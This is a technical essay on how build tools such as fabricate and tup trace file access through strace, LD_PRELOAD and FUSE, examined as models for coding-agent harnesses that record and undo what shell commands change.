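# Build systems and reproducibility packagers that trace file access, as models for recording what coding agents change

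## Why the effects of a shell command are hard to record

A build system turns source files into finished software by running commands such as compilers, and on later runs it repeats only the commands whose inputs have changed. A reproducibility packager bundles a program with the files it needs to run on another machine. Both kinds of tool needed to know which files a command touches long before coding agents existed. An input missing from a build system's list leaves an outdated result in place when that input changes, and a file missing from a package makes the program fail on the other machine. People forget files when they write these lists by hand, so some build systems and packagers make the list themselves, by observing the command while it runs or by restricting which files it can access.

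A coding agent needs a similar list to show its user what it changed and to undo those changes. The agent is a language model that works on a software project through a harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. Most harnesses give the model a tool for editing files and a shell for running commands. The model has to supply the path and the new text to use the editing tool, so the harness can record both. When the model runs a shell command, the harness has only the command's text, its exit code and any output it printed. *Effect capture* means recording what a command changed, rather than what its text suggests it changed. Several current agents do this only partly.

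### The gap in agents' own records

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes a checkpoint before each user prompt and can later rewind the project's files to it. According to Anthropic's documentation, checkpoints do not cover files modified by bash commands. If the agent deletes a file with `rm`, renames one with `mv` or overwrites one with `cp`, rewinding does not undo the change. Rewinding can therefore leave the project in a state that never existed during the session. For example, if the agent updates a module's imports in other files with its editing tool and then renames the module with `mv`, a rewind reverts the imports but leaves the module under its new name.

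Anthropic tells developers who build on Claude Code that the harness backs up a file just before the Write, Edit or NotebookEdit tool modifies it. A shell command triggers no backup, so a rewind generally can't undo its changes. However, a rewind can undo an in-place edit by `sed -i` if Write or Edit had also modified that file in the main conversation, because a backup then exists.

Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, reports the same limit for OPENDEV, an open-source agent. OPENDEV keeps an operation log with one record for each file that the agent's tools create, modify or delete. Each record holds the type of operation, the path, the time, an identifier and the file's earlier content. The undo command reverses the latest record. The list in memory is capped at 50 operations, which Bui says has not been a limitation in practice. The larger gap is that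 the log doesn't record file changes made by shell commands. For example, when `npm install` adds a JavaScript package, it can rewrite the project's `package-lock.json` without adding an entry to the log.

Bui's remedy is a "shadow" repository in git, the version control system, kept separate from the user's own. At every agent step that modifies files, the harness runs `git add .` and `git write-tree` against the project directory and stores the resulting hash, which identifies the state of all the files that git recorded. To undo a step, the harness compares the current files with that state and checks out the ones that differ. Bui calls this perfect file-level restoration, which seems too strong. To leave out build products, the shadow repository uses the project's `.gitignore`, the list of paths that git should skip. Projects often list files of local settings and passwords there too,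 and if a command damages an ignored file, the shadow repository has no copy to restore.

Autohand warns developers that its shell tool emits no file-modified event, so edits by `sed`, a code generator or a build script appear only in `git status`. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness whose file-state tracking also misses changes made through bash.

How often this matters is uncertain. *Trellis* (2026) presents a system that compiles an agent's edits while the model is still writing them. It can intercept shell edits in two forms where the target and the new text are explicit. Everything else, including ordinary `sed` substitutions, git commands and Python scripts that compute their replacement text, goes through unchecked and made up about 5–10% of file modifications in work with mid-size open models in one harness. A smaller experiment suggests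 the problem is less common. Varun (2026), in *Before the First Edit?*, ran a local 14-billion-parameter model 76 times on public software issues, and in all 15 runs that changed Python source, the first change came through an editing tool. But Varun checked only Python files, so a command that rewrote a lock file or a configuration file would not have counted. Even a few per cent is a problem for undo, because one unrestored file can be enough to break the project.

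### Why the text of a command does not settle its effects

An obvious repair would be to read the command line and predict what it will change. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, works partly this way. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the harness, once a user has switched checkpoints on, takes a snapshot before its file tools run and before terminal commands on a fixed list: `rm`, `mv`, `cp`, `sed -i`, output redirects, `git reset` and some others. That covers many common accidents cheaply. It cannot cover a command whose text names no file and no listed operation, such as `make config` in a project whose Makefile contains this target:

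```
config:
	python3 tools/gen_config.py
```

Suppose the script tries to open `settings.local.json`, falls back on `settings.json` if the first file does not exist, writes `src/config.h` and deletes `src/config_old.h`. None of these four names appears in the command or the Makefile. A parser could also read the script, but the script might take its output path from the settings file or an environment variable. In that case, the only dependable way to learn what the script does is to run it.

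Predictions from a command's text can also include changes that don't happen. One of Varun's constructed test actions is a `tee` command that writes to a file but leaves it unchanged, so a recorder that relied on the text would log a change. Another command writes part of its output and then exits with an error, so a recorder that relied on the exit code would miss the change. Varun treats his own text-matching detector for shell writes as a lower bound, and for the live runs he hashes every Python file before and after each action.

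Four terms describe what a full record of `make config` would contain.

- The *read set* is the files that the command read. Here it includes the Makefile, the script and `settings.json`, and also the Python interpreter and the library files it loaded.
- The *write set* is the files that the command created, altered, renamed or deleted: `src/config.h` and `src/config_old.h`.
- A *negative dependency* is a file that the command looked for and did not find, whose later creation could change the result. `settings.local.json` is one.
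- A *pre-image* is the content and metadata of a file just before the command changed it. To undo `make config`, a harness needs the pre-images of both files in the write set, or the knowledge that one of them did not exist before.

Negative dependencies are easy to overlook because nothing on disk corresponds to them. Shal (2014), who wrote the build system tup, gives the standard example in *Clobber Builds Part 2*. The C compiler gcc has an option, `-MMD`, that lists the header files a source file depends on. gcc searches a series of directories for each header but lists only the file it finds. If a programmer later creates a header of the same name in a directory that gcc searches earlier, a fresh compilation would use the new file, but nothing in the list triggers a recompilation. Shal shows that this could be fixed by moving one line of gcc's code so that it saves each path before checking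 whether the file opened. He argues against relying on that fix because Python scripts, shell scripts and every other program in the build would need the same change. He proposes tracking file access for all programs in one place instead.

### The path of one `open()` call

Such a place exists because most programs open files in the same way. When the script tries to open `settings.local.json`, Python calls `open()`, a function in the C library, which most programs share. That function does little more than make a system call, a request from a program to the operating system kernel. Inside the kernel, a layer called the virtual filesystem, or VFS, looks up the path and finds which filesystem is responsible for it. If the file exists, the VFS prepares a file structure and calls that filesystem's own `open()` method, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Overview of the Linux Virtual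 File System*. A successful call returns a file descriptor, a small number that the program uses for later reads and writes. Here the file doesn't exist, so the lookup fails, the call returns −1 with the error code `ENOENT`, and the script tries `settings.json` next.

Shal marks the three links in this chain as places to observe it:

```
program            gen_config.py
   |                  <-- 1. library interposition
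C library          open()
   |                  <-- 2. ptrace
kernel             system call, then VFS
   |                  <-- 3. filesystem wrapper
filesystem         ext4, btrfs and others
```

*Library interposition* means loading a shared library into a program so that its calls to the C library go through logging code first. On Linux, the environment variable `LD_PRELOAD` does this. The method is easy to build and needs no kernel changes, but the names of the functions to wrap vary between versions of the C library. It also can't log a statically linked program's calls to the C library, because the program contains its own copy. Go programs on Linux were statically linked at the time, as was gcc on FreeBSD. Shal found the static linking limit prohibitive, and tup moved from an inserted library to a tracing filesystem.

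The second place to record file access is the boundary between program and kernel. The Linux facility *ptrace*, which the command-line tool strace uses, lets one process stop another at its system calls and inspect them. This works for statically linked programs too, since they also make system calls. Tracing slows the program because the tracer stops it at every system call, whether or not the call concerns a file, and copies file names out of its memory a word at a time. Shal estimated in 2014 that this could easily double the running time of small processes. The tracer also needs upkeep, because system calls differ between operating systems and processors and change over time. For example, the `open()` function in the GNU C library has used the system call `openat` since version 2.26, according to the Linux man page *open(2)*. A tracer that looked only for `open` would miss files opened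 that way.

At the third place, a wrapper sits in front of the real filesystem, records each request and passes it on. On Linux, an ordinary program can do this through *FUSE*, an interface for serving a filesystem. The wrapper's main advantage is that the kernel resolves paths before sending it requests. If a program opens `foo/../bar/baz.txt` and `baz.txt` is a symbolic link to `real.txt`, an inserted library or a ptrace tracer has to combine the name with the current directory and test each part for links. The wrapper instead receives a request to read the link at its full path, then a request to open `real.txt`. But every read and write makes an extra trip between the kernel and the wrapper, and Shal calls the slowdown frustrating at times.

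Wherever a tool traces file access, a list of opened paths is not enough to determine which files a command changed. The flags of an `open()` call show whether the program requested write access, but it may never have written anything. Later `write` calls identify the file only by its descriptor number, so the tracer has to track which file each number refers to. A descriptor also keeps pointing to the same file after another process renames or deletes it. Deletions, renames and permission changes use other system calls. A program can also write to an unnamed temporary file and link it into a directory once it is complete, so that other programs never find it half-written.

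The timing of a recording matters most for undo. If a script opens an existing `src/config.h` with the flag `O_TRUNC`, the `open()` call itself cuts the file to length zero, so a recorder that logs the call afterwards is too late to save the old header. A recorder that has to restore files must therefore delay the call while it copies the original contents, or already have a copy. A log written after the event is enough for a build tool that only has to determine what to rebuild.

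### Comparing the directory before and after

A harness can also compare the files before and after a command instead of monitoring the command while it runs. OPENDEV's shadow repository works this way, and Kiro's *Checkpointing* describes a shadow git repository for another coding agent. Comparison detects a change no matter how it was made, whether by `sed`, by a statically linked binary or by a script three levels down in a Makefile, as long as the change is still there when the command ends and is in the part of the disk that the harness compares.

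Comparing files before and after a command shows only net changes, so a file that the command created and then deleted leaves no trace. The comparison also does not show which files the command read, or which it looked for and did not find (negative dependencies). The harness cannot tell in advance which files will change, so to reverse changes it needs the old content of all of them (hashes like Varun's reveal a change but cannot reverse it). This requirement leads designers to exclude some files. By default, Hermes Agent skips files over 10 MB and directories with more than 50,000 files. It also does not capture the contents of nested git repositories. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a snapshot system that does not restore empty directories, or any permission bit except the one that marks a file as executable. If the workspace is a git repository, that system's rewind does not undo the agent's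 changes to the repository's history.

Comparison is weaker still at *attribution*, deciding which command or agent step caused a recorded file operation. If the user saves a file in an editor while `make config` is running, both changes appear in the same diff. Hermes Agent tries to protect the user's edits by keeping a ledger of the content that its file tools last wrote. On rollback, it skips any file whose current content does not match the ledger. An edit the agent makes with `sed -i` therefore counts as a hand-edit, so an ordinary rollback would leave it in place, even though the harness took a snapshot just before the command so that the edit could be undone. The user can force a full restore, but this also discards real hand-edits.

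### Confining the command

The last approach is to limit what the command can reach. A tool can start the command in an environment that contains only certain files, often using *namespaces*, a Linux kernel feature that gives a process its own view of files, processes or the network. If `settings.json` is missing from that environment, `make config` fails, which reveals an input that nobody had listed. The command cannot have read or changed files outside the environment, but this approach does not show which of the available files it used.

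A sandbox that confines a command can also record its effects. *ShellVis* (2026) presents a tool that runs a shell script repeatedly while its author edits it. To keep these runs from altering real files, the tool uses a sandbox that controls filesystem access and also reports which files each command added, removed or modified. The sandbox does not cover network access or effects on other processes. For agents, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) combines a similar record with *staging*, which keeps a command's changes separate from the real files until someone accepts them.

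## fabricate: reading dependencies from strace output and access times

A tool can observe a command's system calls by running it under strace, which prints each call as a line of text, and parsing the output. memoize, a Python script by Bill McCloskey, was doing this by 2008. McCloskey says that other people had proposed using strace this way, but he knew of no general-purpose implementation. In 1998, Vahdat and Anderson had already described Transparent Result Caching, a system that monitored unmodified programs and tracked each process's input and output files.

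To use memoize, a programmer puts `memoize.py` in front of each command in a build script. memoize skips a command if it has run before with the same options and the files it read have not changed since. McCloskey assumes that the same options and input files always produce the same output, which he says is typically true of compilers.

memoize records only the files that a command reads. Its successor fabricate, which Ben Hoyt wrote at the company Brush Technology and which dates from 2009, also records the files that a command writes. Its `.deps` file therefore holds an approximate read set and write set for each command.

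### One run, step by step

Suppose a user runs the earlier example, `make config`, through version 1.29.3, the latest in the repository of fabricate. fabricate first looks for the exact text `make config` in `.deps`. On the first run it finds no entry, so it starts the command under strace, with options that follow child processes and print up to 16 kinds of system call. A simplified log would look like this:

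```
501 execve("/usr/bin/make", ["make", "config"], ...) = 0
501 openat(AT_FDCWD, "Makefile", O_RDONLY) = 3
501 vfork() = 502
502 execve("/usr/bin/python3", ["python3", "tools/gen_config.py"], ...) = 0
502 openat(AT_FDCWD, "tools/gen_config.py", O_RDONLY) = 3
502 openat(AT_FDCWD, "settings.local.json", O_RDONLY) = -1 ENOENT
502 openat(AT_FDCWD, "settings.json", O_RDONLY) = 3
502 openat(AT_FDCWD, "src/config.h", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666) = 4
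502 exit_group(0) = ?
501 exit_group(0) = ?
```

The number at the start of each line identifies the process. fabricate tracks each process's current directory so that it can resolve relative paths like `settings.json`. A child process starts in its parent's directory, and a `chdir` call changes that directory. fabricate joins the directory to the path and simplifies the result. If the file is inside the build directory, fabricate stores its path relative to the build directory.

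Next, fabricate sorts the files into inputs and outputs. A file is an output if the flags of an `open` or `openat` call include `O_WRONLY` or `O_RDWR`. Other opened files are inputs, as are programs that a process executed and files whose details it requested with `stat`. fabricate then discards paths outside the build directory, paths inside directories whose names begin with a dot, and names that do not exist. It checks for existence after the command has finished, so it also discards temporary files that have been deleted.

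Finally, fabricate merges the lists from all the processes, computes an MD5 hash of each file and saves an entry like this one:

```
"make config": {
    "Makefile":            "input-<hash>",
    "settings.json":       "input-<hash>",
    "src/config.h":        "output-<hash>",
    "tools/gen_config.py": "input-<hash>"
}
```

On the next run, fabricate hashes the listed files again. It reruns the command if any file is missing or has changed, and otherwise skips it.

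The entry stores only one label per file, so a file that the command both read and rewrote appears only as an output. On a first run, fabricate hashes the inputs after the command has finished. If the user saves `settings.json` just after the script reads it, the entry holds the hash of the new version, and the next run wrongly skips the command.

fabricate also saves nothing for a command that exits with an error, even though the log shows what the command wrote. One of Varun's test commands, which writes part of its output and then fails, would leave no entry at all. A build tool can afford this because it will run the failed command again anyway. An agent's harness can't, since the partial output is still in the user's project.

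### What the parser misses

Debian's *fabricate.py*, a copy in the source package of the game Bos Wars, is the much older version 1.13. Comparing the two versions shows what the developers fixed:

| System call | Version 1.13 | Version 1.29.3 |
|---|---|---|
| `open` | input or output, depending on flags | same |
| `openat` | ignored | input or output, depending on flags |
| `stat` | input | input |
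| `lstat` | ignored | input |
| `creat`, `symlink` | ignored | output |
| `mkdir` | input | output, if the call succeeds |
| `rename` | new name is an output | same |
| `chdir` | moves whichever process the parser matched last | moves the process that made the call |
| `unlink`, `rmdir`, `truncate`, `renameat`, `fchdir`, `openat2` | ignored | ignored |

The addition of `openat` matters most because the GNU C library now uses it for ordinary `open()` calls, so version 1.13 would miss almost every file that a program opens on a current Linux system. The newer version still ignores the first argument of `openat`, which can specify a directory by its descriptor number. If a program opens `main.c` relative to a descriptor for `src`, fabricate looks for `main.c` in the process's current directory. Usually no such file exists there, so fabricate discards the access.

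fabricate handles directory changes only partly. It doesn't trace `fchdir`, which changes to a directory by descriptor number. It also doesn't check whether a `chdir` call succeeded, so after a failed call it resolves the process's later relative paths against the wrong directory.

Deletions do not appear in fabricate's records. In the example, the script deleted `src/config_old.h`, but strace printed no line for it because fabricate had not requested `unlink` calls. This omission can also cause a deleted file to return in a later build. Suppose one command creates a file and a later command deletes it. On the second build, fabricate finds the file missing and reruns the first command, which creates it again. The deleting command's entry does not mention the file, so if nothing else has changed, fabricate skips that command and the file stays in the project.

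The example's negative dependency, `settings.local.json`, appears in the log, but fabricate discards it because the file does not exist. If the user later creates that file, fabricate will still skip `make config`, even though running it could now produce a different header.

fabricate records none of a child process's file accesses if a program starts the child with `clone3`, a newer relative of `clone` that is not on fabricate's list of system calls. strace may print a child's first lines before the result of the call that created the child, so fabricate holds the child's lines until that result appears. Because fabricate doesn't look for `clone3`, it never processes the held lines.

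In *fabricate.py*, a discussion with the tool's developers, Haggerty (2009) identified another kind of missing input, the contents of a directory. His example is `ar cr file.a *.o`, which packs every object file in a directory into a library. On Linux the shell replaces `*.o` with the file names before the command starts, so a new object file changes the command's text and fabricate runs the command again. On Windows each program expands the wildcard itself, so the text stays the same. Fabricate 1.29.3 can record a directory that a command opened, but it hashes the directory's name rather than its contents, so adding a file does not change the hash.

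### autoclean: deleting what a command wrote

fabricate's `autoclean` function deletes every file marked as an output in `.deps`, then `.deps` itself, so build scripts don't need the traditional handwritten list of files to delete before a fresh build. It removes directories last, children before parents, and only if they are empty, so a directory that already held one of the user's files is kept.

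`autoclean` is an early use of a write set to reverse commands, and it works when the commands only created files. If `src/config.h` existed before `make config` ran, `autoclean` deletes the new version but cannot restore the old one, because fabricate keeps hashes of files rather than their earlier contents. In-place edits are more dangerous because if a build step runs `sed -i` on a source file, that file becomes an output and `autoclean` would delete it.

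fabricate's own tests include a case like this. One test script moves `originalfile` to `testfile`. Its cleanup function calls `autoclean`, which deletes `testfile`, and then creates a new, empty `originalfile` with `touch`. In the test this is harmless. In a real project the moved file would have been the only copy.

Rerunning the build commands normally recreates a build's outputs, but many of the files a coding agent changes are source files, which no command can regenerate.

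### Access times where strace is missing

fabricate has a second method for systems without strace, such as Windows. Most filesystems store the times at which each file was last modified and last accessed. fabricate notes both for every file in the project, runs the command and notes them again. A new file, or one with a later modification time, is an output. A file with only a later access time is an input. fabricate looks only at the files that exist after the command, so it misses deletions here as well.

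Renames can also make the comparison inaccurate. Renaming a file does not update its modification time, as apenwarr explains in a post on file timestamps. If a command moves an older file over `src/config.h`, the header's modification time goes backwards, and fabricate does not count it as an output.

The method also needs timestamps fine enough to separate one event from the next. On FAT filesystems, modification times have a resolution of two seconds, according to GNU's *Precise file timestamps on Windows*, and fabricate allows for a resolution of one day for access times. A file that changed just before the command and again during it might have the same timestamp after both changes. Before each command, fabricate therefore moves recent timestamps back, and it restores the originals afterwards. But the code restores the original times on every file it did not class as an input, including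 files the command has just rewritten. A tool like make, which relies on modification times, could then treat those rewritten files as unchanged.

A more common problem on Linux is that some reads don't update the access time. Under the usual mount option, `relatime`, a read updates the access time only if the stored time is no later than the file's last change or is more than a day old. If two commands read `settings.json` within an hour, the second read may not update it. Another option, `noatime`, turns these updates off, and Arch Linux's *Make btrfs mount with `noatime`* (2021) requests that the distribution's installer use it for btrfs filesystems.

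fabricate does test whether access times work, but `relatime` can pass the test. fabricate creates a temporary file, sets its times back by a day or so and reads one byte to see whether the access time moves. It does move, because `relatime` records a read when the stored access time is that old. fabricate would then rely on access times in a project where most repeated reads go unrecorded.

The access-time method seems not to work at all in version 1.29.3. The developers added a similar test for a temporary directory, but the code calls Python's `os.walk` without looping over the result, so it never reads the directory. The directory's access time therefore does not change, and fabricate treats access times as unsupported. Without strace, it then runs every command every time and records nothing. The project's tests would not reveal the fault because they skip any method that fabricate reports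 as unsupported.

Even with perfect timestamps, the filesystem does not record which process accessed a file. Haggerty pointed out that fabricate could not use timestamps to separate two commands running in parallel, and the current version allows parallel builds only under strace. Hoyt also warned in the same discussion that if the user edits `main.c` during a build, fabricate marks it as an output and `autoclean` later deletes it.

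The access-time method is also very slow on large projects because fabricate checks every file before and after every command. Haggerty generated a project of about 10,000 files and built it from scratch in 251 seconds with strace and 4,245 seconds with access times.

### Testing Waf's criticism

*Using strace to obtain build dependencies* (2015), by the developer of the build tool Waf, calls fabricate's approach brilliant in theory. He decided not to use it by default in Waf, but he wrote an experimental strace extension, so his objections come partly from practice.

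Tracing with strace limits fabricate's portability because strace is available only on some operating systems, and other tracing tools would need their own adaptations. fabricate's substitute for strace, reading file access times, was unreliable even when it worked.

His complaint about file names also still holds. strace puts a backslash before a double quote inside a file name, but fabricate's pattern stops at the first double quote, so the line does not match and fabricate ignores it. He reported this to the project and published a pattern that handles such names, but version 1.29.3 still has the old pattern.

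He also found that tracing slowed a C++ build from 56 seconds to 88, or 91 including log processing. Haggerty's comparison is more favorable to strace. Software Swirl's *Benchmarking build systems* (2009) reports the same tests with Waf added. Ordinary make took 194 seconds, Waf 207 and fabricate 251, while another make setup and the build tool SCons each took more than 300. So the choice of build tool could matter more than tracing did. On repeat builds with nothing to do, fabricate did worse, taking 18.9 seconds to Waf's 2.7. Much of that time went to repeated hashing, which the current version avoids by caching the results.

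He also objects that some builds need handwritten dependency scanners anyway, for example to process files for the Qt user-interface toolkit. A trace reveals dependencies only after a command has run, so it cannot put the commands of a first build in the right order. This limits a build system but matters much less for a harness, which has to record what a command did rather than choose what to run next. Coetzee, Bhaskar and Necula (2012) also warn, in *A model and framework for reliable build systems*, that mistakes in handwritten dependencies can produce invalid or inconsistent builds.

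The strongest objection to fabricate is that it silently misses some dependencies, as users had already found. Simon Alford, who maintained fabricate, told Neil (2013), in *Failure on Linux/Travis-CI machines*, that fabricate missed some of the system calls tar made. In *Support for Go (golang)* (2015), he guessed that the same was true of `go build`. Version 1.29.3 includes a test that checks whether `.deps` lists the right files when tar creates an archive. But a trace published by Zini shows tar using `openat2` while unpacking an archive, and fabricate does not trace that call. A warning about unrecognised lines would not help, because strace prints only the calls that fabricate specifies.

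## tup: from an inserted library to a tracing filesystem

The build system tup runs each command inside a filesystem that tup itself serves. The kernel turns `open`, `openat` and `openat2` into the same kind of request to that filesystem, so tup, unlike fabricate, does not depend on a list of system calls to trace. Its author, Mike Shal, adopted this design after building an earlier version around an inserted library.

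### The inserted library

Shal began tup in early 2008 as a university course project, and Debian still distributes his journal from that time with tup's source code. He started with library interposition because it was easy to prototype. In his first test, he used `LD_PRELOAD` to load a small library into gcc and print gcc's file accesses while it compiled a short program. As expected, gcc read `main.c` and `lib.h` and wrote `main.o`.

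Saving those accesses as dependencies was harder. gcc starts separate processes for the stages of compilation, and each process loaded its own copy of the library, so the reads ended up in one list and the write in another. Shal wrote a wrapper program that starts a small server before running gcc. Every copy of the library sends its accesses to the server, which combines them into one list for the whole command. A recorder for agents also needs to combine accesses from separate processes, because a single shell command like `npm test` can start many of them.

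Renames caused the next problem. The archiving tool `ar` wrote its output to a temporary file called `stdKBDfV` and then renamed it to `lib.a`, so both names appeared among the dependencies. Shal changed the server to replace the old name with the new one throughout the list. This works for a build tool because the build doesn't need the temporary name, but an agent's record could lose a name that matters. If the agent runs `mv util.py helpers.py`, a list that contains only `helpers.py` lacks the name that an undo has to restore. The recorder can safely drop the old name only if the same command created the file.

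When Shal built 100 C files that each included seven headers, tracing them and saving their dependencies added a modest 12–14% to the time of a plain make build.

tup stopped using the inserted library on Linux because it logged nothing for statically linked programs. An agent's record made this way would miss every change those programs made. tup had moved to FUSE by October 2011, when a contributor noted on AUR's *Package Details* page for tup that it no longer built its preload library.

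Shal later considered going back to the inserted library on macOS, where Apple does not support static linking of the C library. In *OSX*, Shal (2013) timed a link job that took 5.4 seconds by itself, 9.7 seconds with FUSE, and 5.5 seconds with only the system setting that his library needed. The last figure does not include the time needed for logging. The library does not seem to have replaced FUSE, because tup's home page still lists a FUSE implementation as a requirement on macOS.

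### Why Shal did not use ptrace

ptrace can trace statically linked programs, but Shal objected to its slowness and the upkeep it needs. He also considered a combination, with the inserted library for most programs and ptrace for the statically linked ones, but Shal points out that this would mean building and maintaining two tracing libraries.

Roundy (2014), in *would ptrace work?*, suggested that tup use ptrace instead after he spent an hour failing to get its filesystem to mount. He expected ptrace to be simpler and more robust because tup would have nothing to mount or unmount. But he noted that ptrace might not let tup change the contents of a directory listing.

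tup does change listings. A Tupfile, the file that contains tup's build rules, can run a script that prints further rules. tup hides generated files from that script until a rule declares them, so leftovers from an earlier build don't affect which rules the script prints. A filesystem can do this easily because it supplies the listing itself. An agent's recorder has no reason to hide files from a command, so this advantage of FUSE matters less there.

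Path handling matters more. The kernel resolves each path before a filesystem wrapper receives it, so the wrapper avoids fabricate's mistakes with `chdir` and directory descriptors. It also receives the real location of a file behind a symbolic link. If `current` is a link to `releases/v1` and a command overwrites `current/settings.json`, the wrapper receives a request to open `releases/v1/settings.json` for writing. A harness needs that path to undo the change later, because the link may point elsewhere by then.

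### One compile rule, step by step

Suppose a project's `src` directory contains this Tupfile:

```
: |> echo "#define DEBUG 1" > %o |> config.h
: main.c | config.h |> gcc -Ioverride -Icommon -c %f -o %o |> main.o
```

Each rule lists inputs on the left, a command in the middle and outputs on the right. tup replaces `%f` with the inputs and `%o` with the outputs. In the second rule, `config.h` comes after a vertical bar because it must exist before gcc runs but does not belong on the command line. `main.c` includes `config.h` and also `log.h`, which is in the `common` directory.

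When the user runs `tup`, it first scans the project for files whose modification times have changed. It parses the Tupfile and stores the commands and their declared outputs in a database in the `.tup` directory. It then runs the first command, which creates `config.h`, and after that gcc. Both run inside a FUSE mount, so their file requests go to tup, which passes them on to the real filesystem. gcc's requests for the project's files would look like this:

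| File in `src` | What gcc does | What tup records |
|---|---|---|
| `main.c` | reads it | a dependency |
| `config.h` | reads it | a dependency, allowed because the rule lists it |
| `log.h` | looks for it and fails | a ghost node |
| `override/log.h` | looks for it and fails | a ghost node |
| `common/log.h` | reads it | a dependency, although no rule mentions it |
| `main.o` | writes it | an output, allowed because the rule lists it |

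tup checks these accesses against the rule. According to the July 2026 manual for tup, a command may read any file in the project that no other command generates, and it may read a generated file only if its rule lists that file as an input. Without this restriction, tup might run the two commands at the same time, and gcc could read an old `config.h` or find none at all. If the rule omitted `config.h`, tup would report an error.

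A command may write only the files that its rule lists as outputs. For example, if the user adds `--coverage`, gcc also writes `main.gcno`, and tup reports an error until the user adds that file to the rule.

If every access is allowed, tup records which files gcc read. On later runs, it uses this record to determine whether to run gcc again, and uses the declared inputs only to order the commands. If the user removes the line in `main.c` that includes `config.h`, gcc runs once more. After that, a change to `config.h` no longer triggers it, even though the rule still lists the file.

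Shal tested the recording of reads on a real fault in the build of Mozilla's browser code. A script called `embedjs.py` read a header that was missing from the handwritten dependency list, and several developers had spent time tracing the resulting test failures. Shal ran the script under tup without listing its dependencies. tup found the missing header and a second one, added to the project a month earlier, that was also missing from the list.

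### What an agent's harness could reuse

An agent's shell commands come without rules that declare their outputs, so a harness would have nothing to check their writes against. It could still detect writes the way tup does, but it would have to save them instead of reporting them as errors.

tup's response to an undeclared write would be the wrong one for a harness. In a test of the macOS library version, the command `nm` wrote a file that its rule did not list. tup reported that the command had run successfully but that it had failed to save the dependencies. The command had already had its effect, and the full record of it was gone. For a build this is acceptable because the user will correct the rule and run it again. A harness that behaved in the same way would lose its record of the commands that did something unexpected, which are often the ones a user wants to undo.

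tup also allows only one command to write a given file. This makes attribution easy for generated files, since `main.o` can come only from the gcc rule. An agent might change `main.c` with its editing tool, reformat it with a shell command and then edit it again. The harness would need a separate entry for each change, in order, and a pre-image for each one.

One optional feature of tup comes close to using a pre-image. If a rule has the `o` flag, tup compares the new outputs with those from the previous run and skips later commands if nothing changed. It therefore has to keep the old output, or at least a hash of it, until the command ends. A harness could use the same comparison to recognise a `tee` command that rewrites a file with identical contents.

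FUSE also helps separate the agent's changes from the user's, which comparing the directory before and after a command cannot do. With tup, only processes that run inside the mount send it requests. The user's editor runs outside the mount and writes directly to the real files, so tup would not attribute the editor's saves to gcc. But if a command tells a server that was already running, such as Docker's, to write a file into the project, the wrapper misses that write because the server is also outside the mount.

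### Ghost nodes

Shal's first library ignored files that did not exist, so it recorded no negative dependencies. The current version stores them as *ghost nodes*, which are database entries for files that a command tried to access but that don't exist.

In the example, suppose the user later creates `override/log.h` to try a different version of the header. tup finds that the new file matches a ghost node linked to the gcc command and recompiles `main.c`.

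There can be many ghost nodes, because a compiler with a long list of search directories may look for each header in many wrong places before finding it. tup omits them from drawings of its dependency graph unless the user passes `--ghosts`.

An undo can make a negative dependency matter even when nobody creates a new file. The script behind `make config` uses `settings.local.json` if it exists and `settings.json` otherwise. Suppose the agent deletes `settings.local.json` in one step and runs `make config` in the next. If the user then undoes only the deletion, the local settings are back, but `src/config.h` still contains values from `settings.json`. The harness can't detect this conflict from the write set of `make config` or its list of successful reads, but a ghost node for `settings.local.json` would let it warn the user that the header is out of date.

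### The cost of linking libxul

In 2013 Shal was trying to build Mozilla's code with tup. The largest step was linking `libxul.so`, a library that combines most of the browser's compiled code. Shal (2013), in *Linking libxul with tup and FUSE*, found that linking took 39.2 seconds under tup and 19.2 seconds from the command line.

tup does two extra things when it runs a command, passing the file requests through FUSE and updating its database afterwards. To separate them, Shal ran the linker in an example filesystem that comes with FUSE and forwards every request without recording anything. This took 48.3 seconds, longer than tup itself, so FUSE was to blame and the database was not. He also counted the requests:

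| Request | Number |
|---|---|
| get a file's attributes | 37,426 |
| open | 18,732 |
| create | 13 |
| read | 125,373 |
| write | 385,665 |

Reads and writes made up about 90% of the requests, but tup doesn't need them to find dependencies. It only needs to record that the linker opened a file and whether the linker could write to it. Each read or write still had to travel from the kernel to the FUSE program and back, and the linker used only about 65% of a processor because it was waiting for them.

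Shal then changed the Linux kernel and the FUSE library on his machine so that the FUSE program still handled each `open()` but the kernel sent later reads and writes straight to the real file. He also found a second cause of the slowdown. Ubuntu's default power setting raised the processor's speed only under heavy load, and a linker that kept waiting for FUSE often did not produce enough load. He measured the link again with the processor fixed at full speed:

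| Setup | Default power setting | Full speed |
|---|---|---|
| No FUSE | 19.2 s | 19.2 s |
| Example FUSE filesystem | 48.3 s | 28.6 s |
| Example filesystem with Shal's patch | 24.6 s | 20.2 s |
| tup | 39.2 s | not reported |
| tup with Shal's patch | not reported | 18.9 s |

At full speed, the unpatched example filesystem increased link time by about half, so the power setting accounted for much of the original slowdown. Adding the patch reduced the increase to about 5%. Shal also found tup faster than the plain link but could not explain why, and these seem to be single runs, so the result does not show that tracing adds no overhead.

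The libxul link was also an extreme case; Shal notes that most other commands had much less overhead. For an agent, the overhead would depend on how much data a command reads and writes. Searching a few source files would probably slow down very little, while unpacking a large archive could slow down a lot.

### Passthrough in newer kernels

Linux has since gained an official version of Shal's idea, called FUSE passthrough. Phoronix's *FUSE Passthrough Support May Land For Linux 6.9* reported in early 2024 that the patches were waiting to go into Linux 6.9 after several years of work. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FUSE Passthrough*, when the FUSE program receives a request to open a file, it can give the kernel a reference to the real file. The kernel then reads and writes that file directly, including when a program maps it into memory.

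Newer kernels can therefore remove most of the overhead that Shal measured, but only if the FUSE program requests passthrough when the filesystem starts and supplies a real file each time a process opens one. tup does not seem to do this. A patch to tup in the software collection Nixpkgs shows the start of the function where tup would make the request. The original function explicitly ignores the connection settings it receives, and the patch changes it only to turn off an unrelated feature. On a current kernel, tup would therefore still slow every read and write, although the times would differ from those of 2013.

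Another obstacle is that a FUSE program needs `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a powerful administrator privilege, to set up passthrough, according to the Linux kernel documentation. One reason is that the kernel could keep a file open after the program closes it, which would hide the open file from standard tools and let the program exceed its limit on open files. Many users run their coding agent from an ordinary account and would not want to give its harness this privilege.

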